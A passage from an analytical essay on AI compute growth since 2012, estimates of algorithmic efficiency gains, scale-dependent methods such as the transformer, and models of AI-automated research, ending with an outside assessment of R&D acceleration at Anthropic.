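Those figures set an upper limit on how far a developer could have scaled up without waiting for new chips. If OpenAI had rented every other working AI chip in the world, its compute would have grown about ninefold. With the tenfold increase from a larger share, the total increase would have been about ninetyfold. The 5% share is invented and nobody could rent every chip, so the true figure is surely much lower. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. The deal, one of the more dramatic transfers so far, added about a quarter to the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

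### The 3.4-month doubling

OpenAI reported in its 2018 post *AI and Compute* that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about tenfold a year. AlphaGo Zero used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. Before 2012, the doubling time had been about two years, close to the Moore's law trend in computer chips.

Better chips explained part of the 300,000-fold rise in compute, but OpenAI attributed most of it to researchers who found ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. From 2012 to 2014, most projects used between one and eight graphics processors. From 2014 to 2016, the large ones used between ten and a hundred, and adding more would have helped little because the training methods of the time couldn't use them well. New methods then raised that limit, at least for some applications.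 OpenAI aimed for each estimate to be accurate to within a factor of two or three, which is a small error compared with the total rise.

*AI and Compute* (OpenAI, 2018) said it would be a mistake to be confident that the compute used in the largest training runs would stop growing tenfold a year in the short term. Going by public estimates, the trend stopped almost at once. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) puts AlphaGo Zero at 1,860 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6 × 10²³ operations. At tenfold a year, the largest run should have been nearly 400 times bigger by May 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. At six operations per parameter per token, that took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations, only about twice AlphaGo Zero's total.

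Growth then resumed at a lower rate. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. It estimates that the largest known run, xAI's Grok 4 from 2025, used 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If OpenAI's 2018 trend had continued, the largest run would have reached about 10³¹ operations by then, nearly 20,000 times more.

GPT-3 came out 15 months after GPT-2. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that the number of parameters rose a hundredfold and compute rose by roughly as much. At the rates Carey uses, the price of compute can't have fallen by more than about half in that time, so spending on the training run must have risen something like fifty- to eightyfold.

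GPT-3 is a leap on a chart of language models by date, but it barely stands out on a chart of the largest training runs of any kind, because DeepMind had already used compute on that scale for Go. CSET's *AI and Compute*, a report from a Georgetown University research centre, describes the largest models moving from image classification to games and then to text. Each time a developer brings an established scale of compute to a field where people have been spending little, progress in that field can jump even if the record for the largest training run in any field hardly moves. GPT-3's compute cost an estimated $5 million, which is cheap by company standards.

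### Who spends a hundred times more?

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagreed about how often developers should be able to leap like this. Christiano argued that if someone can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, someone else could almost certainly have profited by raising half as much six months earlier to train a weaker AI that would still transform it. On this view, investors seeking profit should fund the intermediate training runs before anyone has the chance to leap past them.

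Yudkowsky answered that the slightly worse AI might well exist but might not produce the exciting result that leads a board to put $100 million into scaling up. In his view, people ignore the technology until something impresses them and then spend heavily, rather than investing in proportion to how good it is.

The AI industry has since gone through a mild version of this. Epoch AI estimates that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and GPT-4 in early 2023, quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity grew at about 6× a year, compared with 2.5× since 2024. The underlying models had been improving for years before a popular product set off the surge.

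Christiano replied that "pulling an AlphaGo" is what happens when a field passes from individual programmers to a large laboratory. A hundredfold increase on a $50,000 project costs $5 million, which a manager at a large company might approve, but the same increase on a $50 billion project costs $5 trillion, several times what the whole world now spends in a year on AI chips and data centres. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if the field went from $100 billion of research spending in its entire history to $1 trillion in a single year.

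Anthropic's compute budget is a useful test because it grew almost a hundredfold from an already large base. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate about 90 times higher. Spending grew around fourfold a year for roughly three years. So Yudkowsky was right that companies would commit fully to scaling compute, and Christiano was right that budgets this large would have to grow in steps. The steps were necessary partly because companies have to fund the increases. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026 alone, from $9 billion to $30 billion, and without growth like that it couldn't have kept raising its compute budget at this pace.

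### The case for expecting a slowdown

OpenAI presented its 2018 trend as a reason to prepare for much more capable systems. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data:

1. Compute had been growing faster than people realized.
2. They had therefore overestimated how much progress each increase in compute bought.
3. They had also overestimated how long compute could keep growing at that rate.
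4. So, barring major changes, progress should slow down fairly soon, and AI should be less advanced than expected when it does.

The second step follows from the equation for the speed of progress. If that speed is known and compute has grown faster than people had thought, either the slope of the curve or the growth of algorithmic efficiency must be lower than they had thought. Garfinkel considered this the default reading because people in other fields, such as drug development, worry when spending rises quickly and output doesn't.

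One can avoid the second step by arguing instead that people had underrated past progress. In 2018 nobody had a good scale for comparing an image classifier with a Go program, so people could have substantially raised their estimates of that progress.

Carey estimated how long the largest AI experiments could keep growing before no one could afford them. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero, including preliminary experiments, at about $10 million and assumed that a private company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, or 2,000 times as much. If compute grew tenfold a year and chips slowly got cheaper, the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years and reach $20 billion in about 3.5 to 4.5 years. A government willing to spend 1% of American GDP, or $200 billion, could sustain the growth for five or six years. Much cheaper specialized hardware might add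 another three or four years.

Carey was right that the trend couldn't last, but lack of money didn't end it. GPT-3 cost a tiny fraction of $20 billion, and growth had already fallen far behind the trend, though Carey did say that his dates were upper bounds. Companies have since spent more on AI as a whole than his ceilings suggest. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026 across all its uses. Epoch AI puts capital spending on AI across the industry at close to $1 trillion a year, equivalent to about 3% of American GDP and three times the share Carey allowed for a government crash programme.

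The slowdown Garfinkel described hasn't happened either. Growth in training compute fell from about tenfold to fivefold a year, a drop of 30% on a logarithmic scale, yet Epoch AI's capability index rose faster in 2024. His reasoning was valid, but it assumed that spending would soon reach its limit. Instead, developers found products whose revenue could pay for more compute, improved their algorithms, and found new uses for the compute they had. His argument is stronger now than when he made it, because spending is too large to multiply by another hundred.

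Carey allowed for one important exception. If human-level AI needs some fixed amount of compute, fast growth could reach that amount before the money runs out, even if the returns along the way are poor. He considered several such thresholds, including the compute needed to simulate a human brain for 18 years, for which his median estimate was 7 million petaflop/s-days, or 6 × 10²⁶ operations. Grok 4 came very close to that figure, about four years later than the 2018 trend implied. It's hard to say how much this means, because the estimates behind Carey's median span more than eleven orders of magnitude, and he assumed that the AI would also need an algorithm as efficient as a human's.

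### New uses that start from a low base

Since 2024 developers have put compute into reinforcement learning and longer inference on a scale that they had not tried before with language models. Reinforcement learning was very cheap to scale at first, because it started as a tiny part of the training bill. If a developer spends $r$ times as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, increasing the reinforcement learning tenfold multiplies the total by

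$$\frac{1 + 10r}{1 + r}$$

At $r = 0.01$, which is probably about right for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, the tenfold increase adds 9% to the total. At $r = 0.1$ it adds 82%. At $r = 1$ it multiplies the total by 5.5, and beyond that the multiplier approaches ten. xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had reached $r = 1$. Developers thus made several tenfold increases that added little to total compute before reaching the point where another would require several times as much.

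Scaling up reinforcement learning gave poor returns even when it took little compute. OpenAI's launch charts for o1 plotted its accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, against inference compute and reinforcement learning compute. Using 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, whereas 100 times more reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the slope. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. The charts for o3, its successor, fit this pattern, with accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

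Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about a hundred times more pretraining compute than the last. By a rough calculation, matching one such step would take a thousandfold increase in compute with inference alone, or a millionfold increase with reinforcement learning alone, because reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference. By late 2025, developers had probably increased reinforcement learning compute a millionfold from their first experiments while at most doubling their training bills. Once the bill has doubled, reinforcement learning makes up half of it, so another millionfold increase would multiply the bill by about 500,000.

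A model that reasons for 30 times as long costs about 30 times as much to run on every question, which quickly becomes expensive for a company with a billion users. But anyone with access to the model can lengthen its reasoning in an afternoon, without a new training run. Someone with a single important problem can pay for far more inference than an ordinary customer would, and gets the stronger system immediately.

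If this explains the recent gains, they should be largely one-off, like the laboratory's move from 5% to 50%. The score rises quickly while the new use catches up with the old ones, then rises at roughly its earlier rate. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues against the inference half of this explanation. A reader's comment there suggests checking whether the cost of running models has been doubling faster than the length of the tasks they can complete. If it hasn't, models are getting better without needing more inference for each hour of human work they replace.

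The low-base arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the slopes are less certain. They come from a few charts of models released in 2024 and 2025, mostly on one mathematics test, and a better training method could change them. Developers also went back to improving pretraining, as OpenAI's loss record for 2026 shows, so inference wasn't their only option once reinforcement learning was no longer cheap.

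### Growth in 2026 and what limits it

Most of these Epoch AI estimates date from autumn 2026. Agents here are AI systems that carry out long tasks by using tools.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Total AI computing capacity, latest year | 2.6× |
| Capacity for running agents, latest year | 4.6× |
| Largest single data centre, August 2024 to mid-2026 | 3.3× |
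| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× |

Capacity for running agents has grown much faster than raw computing power, so the growth in inference length can partly continue after the initial catch-up. But demand may be growing even faster. Epoch AI expects a compute shortage soon, particularly for agents' long-running work.

The leading developers have been increasing their compute faster than the supply of chips has grown, which they can do only by taking a larger share of that supply. In an illustration by Epoch AI, Anthropic and OpenAI together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year. They would hold about 80% within five years if the world's total tripled every year, or in a little over three if it grew 2.6-fold a year, as it did most recently. After that, quadrupling their compute every year would require the world to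 more than double its capital spending on AI every year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Compute growth is already under some strain. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course in June 2026 to exceed their operating cash flow by the third quarter. They would then have to fund the difference from savings, borrowing or investors. The price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in the first months of the year. Power is also a constraint. OpenAI's data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and the company's internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits of gigawatts, so it needs the output of several more large power stations within two years.

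Construction plans point to slower growth too. The capacity of the largest data centre doubled every seven months from August 2024. Epoch AI's list of planned sites has it growing from the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, a doubling time of about ten months. Companies could still announce larger sites, but they have little time left to build them by then. Meta's Hyperion, due to become the largest in January 2028, was already on the list in mid-2026, a year and a half ahead. Outsiders can therefore see this kind of growth coming, unlike DeepMind's hardware for AlphaGo or a company moving its existing chips into one enormous training run.

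If annual spending stopped growing, the stock of compute would still grow for years, because companies would keep adding chips and the chips would keep improving. Suppose spending stays flat after a year in which the stock grew 2.6-fold, chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, and companies keep all their old chips running. The stock would grow about 1.8-fold in the first year and 1.6-fold in the second. On a curve that rises one point for every tenfold increase in compute, a developer with a constant share of the stock would gain 0.26 points from compute in that first year, compared with 0.60 if the stock grew fourfold.

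## Algorithmic progress at fixed compute

GPT-3 (2020) and gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025, took about the same compute to train, but the newer model does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The improvement must therefore come from better methods, including better training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) uses this pair to calculate that the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of two to five every year.

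A better method reaches the same score with less compute, which shifts the whole curve of performance against compute to the left. A chart of historical systems mixes points from many such curves, so a line through them doesn't show how any single method scales. If OpenAI had used GPT-3's methods in 2020 with a thousand times the compute, the resulting model would probably have scored below the line that later models followed.

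### Measuring the shift

To measure how far the curve has moved, researchers choose a level of performance $P$, find the least compute that an old method and a new one need to reach it, and take the ratio:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{C_{\text{old}}(P)}{C_{\text{new}}(P)}$$

If the methods are $t$ years apart, the yearly rate is the gain to the power $1/t$. In 2020 Hernandez and Brown measured this for image classification, using the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 classifier, as the fixed level. As *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* recounts, they found that the compute needed had fallen 44-fold by 2019, which is about 1.7× a year.

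Enough models at exactly the same performance level are often hard to find, so later researchers fitted statistical models relating performance to compute and date. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, cites two such studies. Erdil and Besiroglu found that the compute needed for a given result in computer vision halved every nine months. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 paper led by Ho, used 231 models and found a halving time of 8.4 months. These halving times correspond to efficiency gains of 2.5× and 2.7× a year.

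The fits are less reliable than they look. Laboratories with the most compute often also have the best methods, so it is hard to separate the effect of compute from the effect of methods. The 2024 paper also assumed that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho calls this assumption clearly false and acknowledges Parker Whitfill's critique that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower.

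In their 2025 work on combining benchmarks, Ho and colleagues tried to get around the problem by first estimating the effect of compute within families of models that share a training recipe. They wrote the capability score as

$$s = k \ln C + b$$

where $k$ is the effect of compute and $b$ is the quality of the method. They estimated $k$ from three generations of Meta's Llama models and got an average of 0.168. With that value, $b$ rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The yearly fall in the compute needed for a given score is then

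$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

The estimate's main weakness is its sensitivity to $k$, which is in the denominator of an exponent. Llama 2 gave $k = 0.20$ and a gain of 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 gave $k = 0.12$ and a gain of 20×. When compute seems to help less, more of the progress is attributed to better methods. Ho and colleagues don't know why Llama 3.1 behaves differently, and their full range is 1× to 50×.

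A fall in the dollar cost of training can overstate progress at fixed compute, because it also reflects cheaper hardware and more efficient use of chips. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) compares GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, with nanochat, an open project that matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes attributes roughly a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 8 to better data, 5 to better learning algorithms and 2.5 to code that makes better use of the chips. Only the data and the learning algorithms reduce the number of operations, together by a factor of about 40, or 1.7× a year.

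Byrnes suspects that some insiders' estimates count the same gain twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the extra communication between them cuts the share of their capacity it can use from 60% to 40%. If its engineers then raise the share back to 60%, they may call this a 1.5× algorithmic improvement, but multiplying that figure by the growth in chips would overstate the company's progress. Byrnes offers this as one explanation for the guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that algorithmic progress is about 4× a year, though Byrnes says he has no experience of training language models.

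### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

The highest recent estimate comes from Scher (2025), in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*. He looked at models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of a dozen or so benchmark levels, he fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with the least training compute so far. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 per year at the median level, and by about 60 in a weighted average. Individual levels ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year, which a commenter took as a sign that the method was unreliable. The same commenter still expected very fast progress on this measure, forecasting that the compute needed to reach one recent level would fall by a factor of about 13 within a year.

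Scher distinguishes this *catch-up* progress from progress at the frontier. Catch-up can be faster because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model (distillation). DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance using 3% of the teacher's training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher, which had to exist before DistilBERT could be trained. Distillation therefore spreads existing abilities quickly but does less to create new ones. Scher's figures are more useful for estimating how soon other developers can copy a dangerous ability than for estimating how soon someone will first build it.

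Controlled experiments give much lower figures. Patel and Han, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per model, found that better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold between 2019 and 2025, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Multiplying the two gives 44, but using the 2025 data and recipe together reduced it only about 15-fold compared with the 2019 pair, or 1.57× a year.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports a similar shortfall. The study removed improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7×, but all the changes together gave only 7.9×. Multiplying published improvements together will therefore give too large a total.

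Work on recipes may have been important even if the figure for them is low. Patel and Han point out that many changes to model design made larger training runs possible by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Those changes may save hardly any operations in a small model that would have trained successfully anyway.

The table lists the recent estimates. One is from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), which compared training compute with the length of tasks that models could complete.

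| Source | Basis | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Retrained small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57× |
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Experiments extrapolated to larger scales, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Tadepalli | Four earlier estimates pooled | 2.5× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Llama and Qwen models, task length | 3.5× |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmarks | 6× (1× to 50×) |
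| Epoch AI | Judgement, including later stages of training | 10× (2× to 50×) |
| Scher | Cheapest model at each benchmark level, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Tadepalli gives most weight to the compute needed to run a model, while the others concern training. Scher includes reinforcement learning, which contributed a lot to recent benchmark gains, but Patel and Han leave it out. Models that reason at length also shift some compute from training to use, so comparing training compute alone makes them look more efficient than they are.

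Even with these allowances, a gain of 10× a year is hard to reconcile with the visible changes in methods. Epoch AI notes that it would imply a millionfold gain over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose design isn't radically different from GPT-2's. One explanation is that most of the gain came from data, as Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Another is that some methods save more compute at larger scales.

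### When the curves are not parallel

A single number can describe the gain from a new method only if the method cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance by the same factor at every scale. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the old and new curves are then parallel. If the factor varies with scale, the slope changes too.

The most important known case is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It replaced the LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports experiments with both designs at sizes from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. After subtracting an estimated loss of 1.9 that no amount of compute removes, its researchers fitted these curves:

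$$L_{\text{LSTM}} - 1.9 = 39.7\,C^{-0.067}$$

$$L_{\text{transformer}} - 1.9 = 86.2\,C^{-0.093}$$

On logarithmic axes these are straight lines that cross at about 10¹³ operations. To the left of the crossing the LSTM has the lower loss. To the right the transformer does, and the gap keeps widening. The efficiency gain is the horizontal distance between the lines. Setting the two losses equal shows that it grows with the compute $C$ given to the LSTM:

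$$\text{gain} \propto C^{\,1 - 0.067/0.093} \approx C^{0.28}$$

Every tenfold increase in $C$ multiplies the transformer's advantage by 1.9. If the two slopes were equal, the exponent would be zero and the advantage would be constant.

| Compute given to the LSTM | Compute the transformer needs for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10¹³ | 1× |
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7× |
| 10¹⁹ | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 49× |
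| 10²² | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 340× |

The researchers measured gains of 7.9× to 29×, so the last two rows are extrapolations, and so is the crossing point.

Effective compute depends on the choice of reference method, which is a problem for the concept. A transformer trained with 3 × 10¹⁹ operations has an effective compute of 10²² if the reference method is the LSTM, and 3 × 10¹⁹ if it is the transformer. Both figures are correct, and the gap between them widens as training runs grow.

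The measured rate of progress also depends on the architecture used as the reference. Byrnes imagines that developers switched to transformers in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute until 2025. If the advantage over LSTMs grew tenfold in that time, the usual method would show tenfold algorithmic progress even though nobody had improved an algorithm. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives figures for a similar case, a series of ever larger transformers of one modern type. Their efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with ordinary transformers.

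Developers also improved how they divided a compute budget between model size and training text. In their 2020 scaling-law paper, Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any increase on larger models. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers should increase model size and text about equally. The older advice wasted little compute at the scales where Kaplan and colleagues had tested it, but by 2023 following it would have taken 3.7 times as much compute to reach the same performance.

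The gains since 2012 come to about 3,360× when extrapolated to the 1.3 × 10²² operations of a typical notable model in 2023. Switching from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 352×, dividing the compute budget better for 3.7×, and everything else for 2.6×. The first two make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The statistical estimate for the same period was 22,000×, so most of that apparently steady progress may have come from two changes that became more valuable as compute grew.

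The total is very uncertain. Changing the difference between the two slopes by a quarter moves it to anywhere between 485× and 35,860×, even if the fitted loss at 10¹⁶ operations stays the same. The researchers trained all their models in three days on eight GPUs. They also had far less published experience to guide their tuning of LSTMs than of transformers, and a better-tuned LSTM might have a steeper slope. The exact multipliers are not very reliable, but the two scale-dependent changes remain dominant across the alternatives they tried.

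The remaining 2.6× may also depend partly on scale. Much of it comes from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Their advantage is counted as a constant 2× in the calculation, but *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) found that it grows with compute and predicted that it would exceed 7× at 10²² operations.

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reached a similar conclusion. His team surveyed successive generations of language models and tested individual techniques on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In the tests, three techniques that help at any scale together reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. From the survey, the team estimated that the transformer reduces it by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale. Multi-query attention, which saves memory in large models, made no difference to training at the size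 tested. This is weaker evidence than a pair of fitted slopes, because the team classified techniques partly by which models used them and didn't test each one at several scales.

### If compute stops growing

The growth of algorithmic efficiency $A$ then has two parts:

$$\frac{d \log A}{dt} = n + \varepsilon\,\frac{d \log C}{dt}$$

Here $n$ is the rate at which new methods add efficiency at the current scale, and $\varepsilon$ measures how much the advantage of methods already in use grows with compute. If training compute stops growing, the second term immediately falls to zero. Progress then loses both the direct contribution of compute growth and part of the gain previously attributed to algorithms.

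Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) estimates this effect from an earlier version of the LSTM and transformer results. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months with compute growing as it did historically, but would have doubled about every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10¹⁸ operations. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the transformer, so measured progress would have been much slower in a period without an invention of that size.

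The difference matters for proposals to cap the size of training runs. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold every year, a developer under a fixed cap gains a factor of 243 in effective compute over five years. If efficiency instead doubles every 13 months, the gain is about 25. Forethought concludes that a cap would hold for longer than earlier estimates suggested, and that there is less need to supplement it with restrictions on algorithms research. This conclusion is based on the past rate at one small scale, so it is suggestive at best for caps a million times higher.

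A freeze could also reduce $n$, because some improvements are hard to find without large experiments. Josephson reports Tom Davidson's objection that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few laboratories can afford frontier runs. Josephson answers that the leading laboratories' "small" experiments now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips. That may be enough to reveal most scale-dependent improvements. If so, a freeze at today's level would leave plenty of room for discovery. A cut far below today's level would limit discovery much more.

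Whitfill and colleagues are more pessimistic. In their model, progress is proportional to compute growth, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete.

Patel and Han's result is the most direct evidence that $n$ is above zero, because they compared methods at the same small budgets. At their rate of 1.57× a year, a threefold gain would take almost two and a half years. The rate might be lower for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text and so benefit less from careful filtering. It might be higher if developers can keep producing better data, or if they find new methods faster, perhaps with AI doing some of the research. Epoch AI also observes that capabilities kept improving in a recent year when training compute grew little, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods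 do.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns reinforcement learning. Forethought expects it to be scale-dependent, because developers can only reward a model's successes if it sometimes succeeds, and small models often fail every time. Epoch AI points to a 2025 paper led by Khatri in which better reinforcement learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curves. But Forethought finds no work that shows the compute saved by reinforcement learning as a clean function of compute, as the LSTM and transformer experiments do for the change in architecture. Past progress may also be a poor guide if each new scale makes different methods worthwhile. If compute were frozen at a much higher level, many of those methods could still be undiscovered, and progress at fixed compute could then be faster than it has ever been.

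### Small steps and changes of slope

Algorithmic progress looks fairly smooth in the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that began in May 2024. Entrants try to train a 124-million-parameter language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. By one count, 21 innovations had cut the training time 15-fold. If they had all contributed equally, each would have saved about 12%. The innovations involved almost every part of the process, including the optimizer, the attention mechanism and the number formats. Byrnes mentions one that saved 9% just by updating the programming library.

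Even here, records arrived in bursts. In one analysis, the clearest break came at the twelfth record, when entrants adopted a faster implementation of attention, and later records brought smaller gains on average. The contest measures time, so it rewards code that uses the chips better as well as methods that need fewer operations. Because the model stays small, the contest would show only the small-scale benefit of an improvement whose advantage grows with scale.

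The transformer is the obvious candidate for a large step. During the 2021 arguments about takeoff, some people credited it with a 10- to 100-fold gain over earlier methods. A forum reader checked this against the original transformer paper, which compares translation systems and the compute used to train them. The paper's results don't establish the claim. The gain ranged from none to more than 300×, depending on which systems the reader compared and how, and it differed hugely between translation into French and into German.

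Later work makes the claim look reasonable, at least for the compute available at the time. The 2024 paper led by Ho attributes a 60× gain to the transformer, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* extrapolates to 77× at the scale of 2017. But the transformer wasn't a single invention, since attention, its central component, had already been in use for about three years, often with LSTMs. A chart of the best language-model loss by date shows no clear jump when the transformer arrived, only a possible change of slope.

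A gain of that size is compatible with a smooth chart because the two lines cross. If developers switch methods near the crossing point, performance doesn't jump but improves faster from then on. Performance jumps if they discover the new method late, after scaling the old one well past the crossing. On the fitted lines, developers who switched from LSTMs at 10²² operations would have gained a factor of 340 at once, equal to about four years of compute growth at the historical rate of 4.1× a year.

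Some forum commenters doubt that anyone would have scaled LSTMs that far, since scaling them already brought poor returns at around 100 million parameters. They think the field would have stalled and left its compute unused until someone found a better method. Others reply that researchers would have found something else in the meantime, but neither claim can be tested.

Long delays are also unlikely because the advantage of a scale-dependent method becomes harder to miss as compute grows. Forethought points out that even a badly built transformer would easily beat an LSTM at 2026 scale. One actual delay was the mistake in dividing compute between model size and text, which lasted from 2020 to 2022. Byrnes suggests that developers were slow to notice it because it made little difference until training runs became huge, and because finding it required many expensive runs. Correcting it was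 equivalent to having 3.7 times as much compute at 2023 scales, a little less than one year of compute growth.

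## When AI does the research: feedback with the stock of chips held fixed

People have found nearly all of the better methods so far. If AI systems take over that work, a developer could improve its models much faster without buying more chips. This is the strongest objection to plotting progress against training compute, because capability would rise while training compute stayed the same. The chart would show a vertical line, and a reader couldn't tell whether the rise took ten years or ten weeks.

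Plotting progress against effective compute doesn't help much, because researchers infer effective compute from performance. A model that AIs designed in a month would fit the curve as well as one that people designed over five years.

### Whether the loop speeds up or fades

In a *software feedback loop*, AI improves AI algorithms, which yields better AI researchers, with the stock of chips held fixed. Each improvement gives the developer more research labour, but it also uses up an easy idea and leaves harder ones. A simple model sets the two effects against each other:

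$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,R^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency $A$, and $k$ is a constant. $R$ is research input, the amount of useful research work done per month. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how strongly progress responds to $R$, and $\beta$ measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

$R$ grows only as fast as the developer can hire when people do the research. If AI does it instead, doubling $A$ lets the same chips do roughly twice as much AI work, so $R$ is proportional to $A$ and the growth rate becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Growth accelerates if $\lambda/\beta$ exceeds 1. This ratio is the number of doublings of efficiency that each doubling of research input can sustain. If one doubling of input produces 1.5 doublings of efficiency, the developer gets back more AI labour than it put in, and each doubling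 of efficiency takes less time than the one before.

This leaves out experiments. AI researchers can have ideas as fast as they like, but they still need chips to test them. A common way to include this is to write research input as

$$R = L^{\alpha} K^{1-\alpha}$$

where $L$ is labour and $K$ is experiment compute. With the chips fixed, $K$ doesn't grow, so $R$ rises only as $A^{\alpha}$ and the condition for acceleration becomes

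$$\frac{\alpha\lambda}{\beta} > 1$$

Suppose $\lambda/\beta = 1.5$ and labour and compute matter equally, so $\alpha = 0.5$. Then the product $\alpha\lambda/\beta$ is 0.75 and the loop fades. It would accelerate if $\alpha$ were above two thirds or $\lambda/\beta$ were above 2, with the other value unchanged. The table shows this case with $\lambda = 1$, $\beta = 2/3$ and a first doubling of efficiency that takes six months. All of these values are invented.

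| | Labour alone matters (1.5) | Experiments need compute (0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| Fifth doubling | 2.4 months | 9.5 months |
| Tenth doubling | 0.75 months | 17 months |
| All ten, a thousandfold gain | 26 months | 8.9 years |

Efficiency keeps rising even when the feedback loop is fading. In the right-hand column it rises a thousandfold in under nine years with no new chips, compared with just over two years in the left-hand column. Almost all of the difference comes from one exponent that nobody can read off a scaling curve.

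### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look at whether AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from mid-August to late October, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, although they give it access and free tokens.

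The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the single score that Epoch AI fits to a model's results on many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4.

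The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to fit. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. So the benchmark data alone can't exclude a very small acceleration. Most of the team still judged, partly on evidence they couldn't publish, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They said a factor of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them.

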